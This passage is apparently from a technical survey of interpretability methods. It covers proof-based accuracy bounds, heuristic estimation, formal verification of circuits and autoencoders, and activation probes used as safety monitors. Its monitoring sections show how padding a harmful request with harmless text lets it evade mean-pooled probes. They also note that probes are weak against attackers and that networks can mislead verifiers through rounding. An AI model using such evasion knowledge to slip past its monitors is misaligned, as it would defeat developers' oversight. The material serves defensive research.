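If the margin is 5 and the limit is 3, the network is provably right on that pair. If the limit is 6 instead, the program counts the pair as wrong, regardless of the network's actual answer. The program is sound, meaning it never reports more than the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false.

On 100 networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and proved nothing for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks didn't fit the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Among the 55% of networks with no such deviation, the average bound was 91.7%.

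A similar program based on cosets proved a lower bound of only 0% on accuracy for every network. Intervention tests had been much less informative about the coset explanation. Stander and colleagues had run several, and the results didn't contradict it. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that the coset explanation cannot fit, the results still didn't contradict it.

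### Whether a tight, short proof shows understanding

The claim is that a short proof of a tight bound must rest on a good explanation. Neither quality is enough to show understanding on its own, since a long brute-force proof can give a perfect bound and a short proof can show merely that accuracy is at least 0.

The cubic proof is a partial counterexample because it proves 95% accuracy with about four million times less computation than brute force, yet uses almost nothing about how the model finds the largest number. It relies mainly on the architecture, in which one attention head takes a weighted average, and checks the rest by enumeration. The sub-cubic proofs use much more of the mechanism but prove lower accuracy bounds. To credit an explanation, a researcher should therefore compare its proof with both brute force and the best proof available from the architecture alone.

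The bound also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. For example, two parts of a model might add 10 and −8 to the right answer's lead on one input, and 1 and 1 on another. The lead is 2 on both inputs, but a proof that takes each part's worst value separately can only guarantee 1 − 8 = −7. Gross and colleagues found a way to reduce this kind of looseness, which raised their sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same number of operations and unexplained dimensions. Their knowledge of the model suggested where the method would help, but the first bound was clearly a poor measure of what they understood.

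A good explanation can also give a poor bound. The integral explanation in the modular addition models was accurate to within 5%, but the proof could only show 70% or better. The coset explanation is partly true, since all the networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined have the coset pattern, but it leaves so much unspecified that assuming the worst about the rest gives a bound of 0%. They concluded that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is not strong evidence against one, because turning an informal explanation into a proof always involves choices that might be bad.

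The first half of that conclusion is reasonable for their own program, which builds the idealised network from the explanation. An explanation that didn't fit the weights would therefore almost certainly produce a limit larger than the margin. But the proof shows only that the network gives the right answers. A different explanation of the neurons' roles would get the same bound if it led to the same idealised network.

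An explanation can also yield a useful bound while omitting something important. Yip and colleagues explained the MLP as an integral and obtained a valid bound, but found a gap when they compared their formula with an older one. Theirs fitted the model's final scores worse (an R² of 0.86 compared with 0.98) because it left out weaker, secondary frequencies in the neurons, which help the model when the main calculation gives the right answer only a small lead.

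Within one type of proof, better explanations seem to give tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends on a single pattern, the size of each number. Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models in which that pattern was more dominant, although in the clearest case this explained only 41% of the variation. Across all types of proof, however, more understanding went with looser bounds, because the proofs that used the most understanding also simplified the model the most.

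Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make a more general case for the method. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they list the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and judge compact proofs promising because they account for many of these, including accuracy (through the tightness of the bound) and simplicity (through the shortness of the proof). This is a good reason to prefer compact proofs to a score for accuracy alone, but the result still depends on how well somebody wrote the proof.

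### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might deal with compounding errors by estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, works on this approach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes the organisation's research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations rather than ordinary-language ones.

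A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, and checks whether the proof is valid. ARC wants a similar program, a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. It treats things as unrelated unless an argument shows a connection. In the earlier example with 100 small components, it would estimate a typical shift of about 1 point rather than the worst case of 10.

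ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates what this could achieve. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent events all happen, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total. This estimate could be far too low if the events were not independent. If they always happened together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a correlation, whereas someone making a heuristic estimate only presumes there is none.

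ARC's explanations don't have to make sense to people. They can be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read, provided the estimator can use them. Because an explanation could simply state the answer, ARC requires that the same explanation help with many randomly chosen questions about the network, and that the estimates be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

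The estimator also mustn't assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose it uses arguments to estimate that a network's average output is 0, then checks 100 of about a million possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. It should raise its estimate to only about 0.0001, whereas random sampling would average the 100 outputs and give 1. ARC accepts such a small increase because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tests.

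*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents the most advanced result so far. It estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights, over random inputs, without running the MLP on any of them. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer. It tracks the activations' averages, how pairs of them vary together and, for more precision, higher-order patterns that a Gaussian distribution wouldn't have.

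For networks n neurons wide, the method reaches an average squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the advantage was even greater for rare events. Using as much computation as N samples would take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. However, it often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised the code for the hardware.

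The theorem that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved limits the error averaged over randomly chosen networks. Unlike an accuracy bound for a specific network, it leaves open that the estimate for any particular network could be far off. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error, and polynomial activation functions rather than the ReLU used in most of the experiments.

The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, where training can make particular higher-order patterns important. ARC hopes to record these patterns as they form during training and pass them to the estimator as advice. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC wrote that the group didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC had earlier hoped to use explanations to detect anomalies, but that work is mostly on hold.

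ARC has since opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates for random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says the ultimate goal is to do the same for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

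## Circuits checked by solvers and formal verifiers

Gross and colleagues had to work out their proofs for one small architecture at a time. Verifiers are general-purpose programs that automatically prove properties of neural networks. Researchers have mostly used them on image classifiers and control systems, but three studies from 2026 applied them, or similar exact methods, to circuits and other explanations.

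### The verification problem

A verifier receives a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a set S of forbidden outputs. It tries to prove that

f(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1/255 at each pixel, and S might contain every output that gives a wrong class the highest score. Pixel values can vary continuously here, so X is infinite and nobody can check its images one at a time.

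Many verifiers work by finding limits on the output. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5),

where outputs of 0.6 or more are forbidden. The highest real output is 0.5, at x = 0.5. A verifier could prove the property by trying tighter and tighter bounds:

1. **Intervals.** The first ReLU outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so y is at most 1. This is too loose because it ignores that both depend on the same x.
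2. **Straight lines.** For these values of x, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below the line 0.25(x − 0.5). Putting the lines in place of the ReLUs gives y ≤ 0.75, which is still too high.
3. **Splitting.** If x is negative, both ReLUs output 0, so y = 0. If x is positive, the first ReLU outputs exactly x, and the line 0.5(x − 0.5) is a better lower limit for the second. This gives y ≤ 0.5, which proves the property.

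*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between a ReLU and the lines that bound it the relaxation error. Splitting on a neuron removes that neuron's error but doubles the number of cases. Researchers call the whole procedure branch and bound.

A constraint solver instead searches for a violation of the property. It writes the network as a list of equations and inequalities, adds the forbidden condition, and looks for values that satisfy them all. In the example, it would look for an x that makes y at least 0.6. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds. For each ReLU, either the input is negative and the output is 0, or the input is positive and the output equals it. Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, splits a neuron into these two cases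 only when other methods fail, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019).

*When to Trust AI* (2023) explains that the solver will eventually prove the property or find a counterexample, because it describes the network exactly. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, and the general problem is NP-hard, so verifiers often run out of time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets a sound verifier answer "verified", "counterexample" or "unknown". "Unknown" means only that the bounds were too loose or the time too short, and the property may still be true.

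### What verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers were much harder, and the competition's two vision transformers had only two or three layers with three attention heads. They classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

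One set of problems used text, including requests for medical advice. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gave the right label to every point in a box around a sentence's embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning. The proof did not cover the language model that produced the embeddings.

Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition included problems with known answers. In 2025 the organisers also found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited such differences by building networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. The gap between exact and rounded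 arithmetic, which Gross and colleagues left to later work, can therefore make a proof misleading.

### Proving that a circuit agrees with its network

A verifier normally examines one network, but checking a circuit requires comparing two. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network, which feeds the same input to both and outputs the scores from each. The circuit agrees with the network throughout the region if the verifier proves that no input there makes their scores for the correct class differ by more than a tolerance δ.

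This first version sets everything outside the circuit to zero. To test other ablations, Hadad and colleagues gave the two halves different inputs. The circuit processes a fixed image x, while the full network processes any image z from the region. Components outside the circuit take their activations on z, so the verifier covers every patch the region can supply, whereas resampling ablation would try only a few.

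Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. They started from the full network and went through its components one by one, removing each one only if the verifier could prove that the rest still agreed. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on the sample images. The table shows the results for changes to the input.

| Task | Components in network | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proven | Sampled circuits that passed the proof | Average time for a proven circuit |
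|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Each sampled circuit took less than a second to find. The proven circuits all pass, but only because the search never accepts a circuit that fails. Most of the sampled circuits disagreed with the network on some input very close to the images used to find them. Similarly, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation agreed with the network under every patch from the region.

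Each proof covers only three test images of one class and inputs very close to them, not a whole task. A different set of three images generally leads to a different circuit. The tolerance was also generous. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2 points, so the proof doesn't guarantee that both choose the same digit.

With larger input regions, the proven circuits included nearly the whole network, so they explained little about it. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of the digits change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average proven circuit grew from 16 of the 31 components to 29. When they doubled the allowed change for the taxiing network, the average circuit had 7.9 of its 8 components. Some of this growth may be due to the verifier, because a component presumably also stays in the circuit when the verifier runs out of time.

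### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Proof also makes it possible to say exactly what a "minimal" circuit is. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four definitions with a network that has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. It combines six components using XOR, written ⊕, with 1 as true and 0 as false:

b ⊕ a ⊕ a ⊕ (a ⊕ b) ⊕ (a ⊕ b) ⊕ 0 = b.

If the components are v₁ to v₆ in that order, the pairs cancel and the network outputs b. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs b for every input.

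| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The whole network is only quasi-minimal because v₆ is always 0 and can be removed. The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of the five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal, but v₂ and v₃ cancel each other and can be removed together.

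A search that removes one component at a time can miss such pairs. Hadad and colleagues proved that this search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also gave conditions that guarantee this property. One is that activations taken from different inputs can be combined and still count as possible activations of the network. This is a strong assumption because later activations depend on earlier ones.

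Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. If removing A and B together breaks the network, and the same assumption holds, every faithful circuit must contain A or B. Hadad and colleagues collected many such groups of components and computed the smallest set that includes at least one component from each group. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set. In some experiments on digits, the simple search found a circuit of that size, which proved it was as small as possible.

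A minimal circuit isn't necessarily the only explanation. In this example, one circuit uses v₁, which copies b, and another uses v₂ and v₄, which recover b by combining a with a ⊕ b. Both circuits are subset-minimal. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple minimal circuits in their XOR networks.

### A language-model circuit built for checking

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit decides whether an open quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani defined four properties over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

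- **Equivalence.** On every prompt, the circuit chooses the same mark as a short reference program.
- **Invariance.** Changing parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the task doesn't change the choice.
- **Edge necessity.** For every connection in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which setting that connection to zero changes the choice.
- **Robustness.** The choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

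Robustness must hold for infinitely many possible changes, but one formula can check them all. The model computes the score for each mark by multiplying the residual stream by a list of weights, u for the correct mark and v for the wrong one. If each number in the residual stream changes by at most ε, the correct mark's lead shrinks by at most ε Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|. In an invented example where the lead is 3 and the sum is 200, changing each number by up to 0.01 shrinks the lead by at most 2, so the model still chooses the correct mark. The same holds for any change below 0.015.

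Ordinary transformers are very hard to encode for a solver. Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and these products of unknown quantities make the formulas nonlinear. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, adds division and square roots. Somani therefore changed the model before verifying anything:

1. The model used sparsemax in place of softmax, the standard function for computing attention weights, and a simpler activation function in its MLPs. Both replacements are made up of straight-line pieces.
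2. Further training removed all 25 layer normalisations.
3. Short programs replaced the attention patterns of two heads. They choose which positions to attend to from the tokens and their order.
4. A last round of training adjusted only the matrices with which these two heads read and write. Somani froze all other parameters and recorded digital fingerprints of them to show that they hadn't changed.

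The first two steps made the model slightly worse at predicting text, with a loss of 3.206 compared with 3.134 for an ordinary model trained the same way. The other two steps raised its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from 24.7 to 25.6.

The final circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to one of the programmed heads, and from that head to the output. It satisfied all four properties. Every connection was necessary for 640 prompts, and the smallest safe change to the residual stream was 0.0151. The whole check took 67 seconds and required no search, because fixing the prompt also fixes the program's choice of positions, and the rest is exact arithmetic with fractions. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to compare the choices.

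Somani built this circuit after failing to find an exact one in the unmodified model. In each of three rounds, Somani searched for circuits using one set of prompts, then tested the chosen circuits once on new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, the circuits got 247 of 256 new prompts right in the first round and 255 of 256 in the second. In the third, the bracket circuit got all 512 right but contained all 144 of the model's attention heads, while a quotation circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt. A single miss disproves a claim about every prompt, even when average accuracy is very high.

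The 1,280 prompts are the ones from the last round, including those used to test the 17-connection circuit, so no new prompts were left for the final circuit. Somani makes no claim about other prompts and reports a very short one on which the circuit fails. Somani also writes that the "verified object is a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model."

Even in the modified model, the circuit isn't the only way to get the answer. With both programmed heads set to zero, the full model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. It got the same score with those heads set to zero before the programs were installed, so the training hadn't created this backup. The proof of necessity therefore applies only to the circuit on its own, and an engineer who wanted to stop the model from closing quotations couldn't rely on the proof to find the right part to remove.

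### Stand-ins for a layer

Large language models are hard to explain one neuron at a time because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often train a second, more readable network to replace part of the model, then interpret that network instead.

A sparse autoencoder is a stand-in that takes an activation h and tries to reproduce it:

SAE(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ≈ h.

The matrix W₁ turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and φ sets most of them to zero. W₂ then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain. One autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a typical input. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it replaces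 a computation instead of describing a single activation.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified how closely such stand-ins match the original. They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model on a region H if, for every activation h in H, no number in its output is off by more than δ. For a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder respectively, this means

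‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ and ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ.

They started with a sentence, replaced words before a chosen target word with synonyms, and recorded the target word's activation at one layer each time. H is the smallest box that contains all these activations. The verifier then follows the box through a network that computes the difference between the original and the stand-in. It represents the box as a zonotope, the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding any multiple between −1 and 1 of each of several vectors. Linear layers turn one zonotope exactly into another. At other layers, the verifier uses a linear approximation and enlarges the zonotope to cover the error.

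For GPT-2, the certified error of the autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, about as much as the activations changed between paraphrases. The certified error grew in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the growth wasn't just due to a weakness of the verifier.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the error region, which reduced the certified error by about 90%. The median error was still around 50, for boxes that typically extended only 0.7 in each direction. A bound that loose gives little information about how well the autoencoder reproduces an activation.

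### How many features survive

Someone who checks a model's features for danger needs them to stay active when the wording changes. Ladner and Althoff looked at the 20 strongest features for each sentence and calculated the lowest and highest value every feature could take in the box. A feature certainly stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only two or three of the 20 passed this test, even after retraining.

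The other 17 or 18 don't necessarily disappear, because the test assumes that all the competing features could reach their highest values together, which may be impossible. Ladner and Althoff also searched the box for activations that changed the features as much as possible. On average across GPT-2's layers, with one word replaced, the features that remained were equivalent to about 11 of the 20. The true worst case usually lies between what an attack like this finds and what a proof guarantees.

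The box also contains activations that no paraphrase produces. In one example, the sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and it activates several biology features in Gemma 2 2B. Ladner and Althoff built a box from versions with a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone", and searched it for a point where the biology features were no longer among the strongest. They found one, but they don't show that any sentence leads to it. The result shows that small changes to activations can push these features out of the strongest group, but it is weaker evidence that a synonym alone would mislead a safety check.

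A change in the autoencoder's features isn't necessarily an error. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word for 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym, so the features of a faithful autoencoder should sometimes change too. Stability alone would be a poor goal, since an autoencoder that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable.

### Why layer-by-layer proofs don't cover the whole model

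To verify a stand-in for every paraphrase, a verifier would have to track all possible inputs through each layer of the model. Approximation errors build up from layer to layer, as they did in Gross and colleagues' proofs, and the regions containing the possible activations soon become too large to be useful. Ladner and Althoff instead built a new box at each layer from sampled activations.

Suppose a proof about the first layer covers inputs between −1 and 1 and shows that the outputs lie between −3 and 3. If the proof about the second layer also covers only inputs between −1 and 1, it doesn't apply when the first layer outputs 2, which could happen on a paraphrase outside the sample. Both proofs are valid, but they don't combine into a proof about the two layers together.

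The proofs would combine if each layer's possible outputs fitted inside the next layer's box. For the layer 6 autoencoder, the box was still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest enlarging the boxes, using more computation to get tighter bounds, or retraining the model so that its activations vary less, which would again mean verifying a modified model.

A statistical guarantee avoids this problem by covering the average case instead of the worst case. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced one layer's activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it and derived a bound on the original model's expected loss. The bound uses measurements from held-out data, including how much the replacement changes the loss. They obtained informative bounds for models as large as Llama-3-8B. However, a bound on average loss can't rule out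 that the reconstruction omits the feature that matters for a particular sentence.

### Whether agreement is worth proving

Somani argues that such narrow results are still useful because they are precise and because a failed proof can produce a counterexample. In one of Somani's smaller experiments, a proposed program for tracking quotation marks agreed with a circuit on every example in the dataset. A solver then found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program gave the wrong answer. Ordinary tests had also missed a similar weakness in the sampled circuits in the vision networks.

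A more serious objection is that most of these proofs, like faithfulness scores, are about agreement with the network rather than safety. If a network gives dangerous advice, a circuit that provably agrees with it gives the same advice. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in can also match a layer closely without having a feature for the danger someone is looking for. Their error bound doesn't test the features' labels.

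Somani's equivalence property is closer to what engineers mean by verification, because a few lines of code can specify which quotation mark is correct, while no such specification exists for harmless advice.

Agreement could still be one step in a proof of safety. Suppose every score from a circuit is within 2 points of the network's, and the circuit always scores a forbidden answer at least 5 points below a permitted one. The network must then also prefer the permitted answer, by at least 1 point. But this proof is probably no easier than verifying the safety property on the network directly, because the joint query that establishes agreement already contains the full network. The circuits may not be much simpler than the network, either. When Hadad and colleagues required every score to stay within 4 points, the proven circuits for handwritten digits contained 28 of the 31 components on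 average.

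## How a probe comes to be called a monitor

Patching and proofs test an explanation of what a network computes. A probe doesn't need one, because it only has to detect a pattern in the activations that correlates with a label. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, and Kramár and colleagues describe the probes' original purpose as diagnostic. Researchers froze a trained network and fitted probes to its activations to learn what information a linear classifier could extract from each layer. For example, if a probe can tell past tense from present at layer 10 but not at layer 2, researchers have learned something about the network, and they don't need to act on any particular sentence.

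More recently, researchers have trained the same sort of classifier to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations and deception. The arithmetic can be the same as in a diagnostic probe. To turn the probe into a working safety device, a developer has to add a label for something people worry about, a threshold, a place in the system that serves the model to users, and a response when the threshold is crossed. Many researchers call the probe a monitor as soon as it has the label.

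Choosing the label means deciding what counts as a problem. For example, the same cybersecurity skills can help both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic trained the safety classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept in order to catch more attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error on validation data. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted 10 times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

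The probe's place in the serving system determines which text it scores, and whether it does so before or during the model's answer. If the probe flags the text, the system might refuse the request, run a second check, or switch to a less capable model.

### From token scores to a decision

Suppose a user asks how to get past the login page of a web server. To keep the example small, the request has six tokens and each activation has only two numbers. The probe scores each token's activation x as w·x + b. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, an activation of (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. Suppose the six scores are −2, −1, −2, 3, 4 and −2.

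The developer then has to pool these token scores into one score for the request. The simplest way is to take their mean. Another is to take the highest value reached by a moving average that starts at 0 and, at each token, moves halfway to that token's score. The table compares several methods on the request alone and on the same request followed by 94 tokens of harmless text that each score −2.

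| Pooling method | Request alone | With harmless text added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0 | −1.88 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 |
| Highest mean of two neighbouring tokens | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Highest moving average | 2.375 | 2.375 |

An attention probe also takes an average, but learns from the training data how much weight to give each token.

The function σ converts the pooled score to a value p between 0 and 1. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, two thresholds determine what happens next:

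- If p ≤ τ₁, the system treats the request as harmless.
- If τ₁ < p < τ₂, a language model reads the request and gives the verdict.
- If p ≥ τ₂, the system treats the request as harmful.

If τ₁ is 0.2 and τ₂ is 0.95, the moving average gives a p of about 0.91, so the request goes to the language model. The language model might let it through because the rest of the text suggests that the user is testing their own server. With the mean and the added text, p is 0.13, so the system would let the request through without a second check, even if the user were breaking into somebody else's server.

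Researchers at Anthropic worked out the cost of a simpler cascade, which has one threshold and passes on everything above it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate it as

cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of harmless requests that reach the second stage. They ignore harmful requests because they assume these make up a negligible share of real traffic. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, the second classifier costs as much as the main model itself, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. The saving has a price, which the researchers acknowledge: an attacker who gets a low score from the cheap first stage never faces the expensive one.

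### Monitors scored on stored data

A paper may use "monitor" to mean a classifier that researchers have only scored on a dataset, a component they propose for deployment, or a system that runs on live traffic. The evidence differs across these three uses.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a classifier that predicts a behavioural label. In its experiments, an open model answered each question twice, once normally and once with a hint or an injected instruction that favoured one answer. The label was positive if the model gave the favoured answer only in the second run. The monitor had to predict the label from the second run alone.

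The monitors in the main comparison reached average AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on four models, at most 0.014 above the best monitors trained on altered versions of the same conversations. For convenience, the researchers replayed stored conversations through the model to recreate its activations. The experiment did not require a threshold, a response, or detection of the behaviour as it happened. The results indicate that the classifier separates examples of this kind well, but not that anyone has used it to oversee a running model.

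Another offline study deals with a practical problem for anyone who does want to deploy a probe. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer who changes the model may have to collect new labels and train a new probe. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to avoid this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, or anchors. They join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector g(x), then compute

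R(x) = [angle between g(x) and g(a₁), …, angle between g(x) and g(aₖ)],

where a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. If an input's vector is at 30° to the first anchor's and 80° to the second's, its first two coordinates are 30° and 80° (the researchers use radians). Another model has different activations, perhaps with more layers, but its description of the input has the same number of coordinates. Bakker and Louizos can therefore train a probe on one model, freeze it, and apply it to another without any labels from the second.

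They did this for trivia questions, unsafe replies and mathematical reasoning. In each setting, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the model being tested. On one dataset of unsafe replies, the AUROC was 0.864 after transfer and 0.949 without it, so the transferred probe kept 81% of the margin above 0.5 (0.364 / 0.449). Ordinary probes moved between two models whose activations had the same length did no better than chance.

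Transfer sometimes failed completely. Transferred probes for whether a solution to a maths problem would turn out correct scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was there but the transferred probes didn't detect it. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many positives the probes caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. A developer who moves a probe to a new model therefore still needs some labelled examples from that model to check that the probe works, which reduces the benefit of not needing them for training.

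### Monitors proposed for deployment

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) looks for conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. These conversations aren't necessarily harmful, but a developer may want to check them more carefully.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the training examples and trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six other datasets labelled by GPT-4o, including medical records and mental health conversations. The best probes had an AUROC similar to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, while using about a millionth of the computation. Attention probes and others that averaged over the whole text did best, probably because the stakes often depend on context rather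 than on a few words.

At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They proposed using a probe as a first filter, where a false alarm only adds some computation.

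In the cascade, the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median go to a language model, and the final score for each is the average of the probe's score and the language model's. This often worked better than either method alone. Even a language model that did worse than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

The test was easier than deployment would be, because the researchers removed ambiguous examples and made half of each dataset high-stakes. The cascade also depends on this balance, since it passes cases with scores near the median to the language model. When half the examples are high-stakes, the median falls roughly between the two classes, where the hard cases are. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and the cascade would send those to the language model instead.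 A deployed version would need fixed thresholds or some other way to choose which cases to pass on.

In an Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also proposed probes as a first stage, in this case for prompts about biological weapons. They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language model they tested. A probe with a moving average did better than a classifier that used about 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. Putting the moving-average probe in front of the strongest classifier cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance.

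That result is little evidence of how the probe would perform against attackers who know about it. Some of the harmful test prompts came from people who had been trying to defeat a different defence on a different model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do relatively worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

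In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) put the whole cascade inside one probe. The probe first computes the usual linear score and stops if it is clearly high or low. Otherwise it adds terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups, until the score is clear or there are no terms left. For some models and categories of harmful prompt, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues write that one can train probes offline and then use them as "real-time monitors", but their experiments classify labelled prompts from a public dataset.

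### Long prompts at Google

The numerical example above, in which harmless text hid a suspicious request, simplifies a problem that Kramár and colleagues found with Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by placing a request before, after or between large collections of code. The table shows the results for some of their classifiers.

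| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

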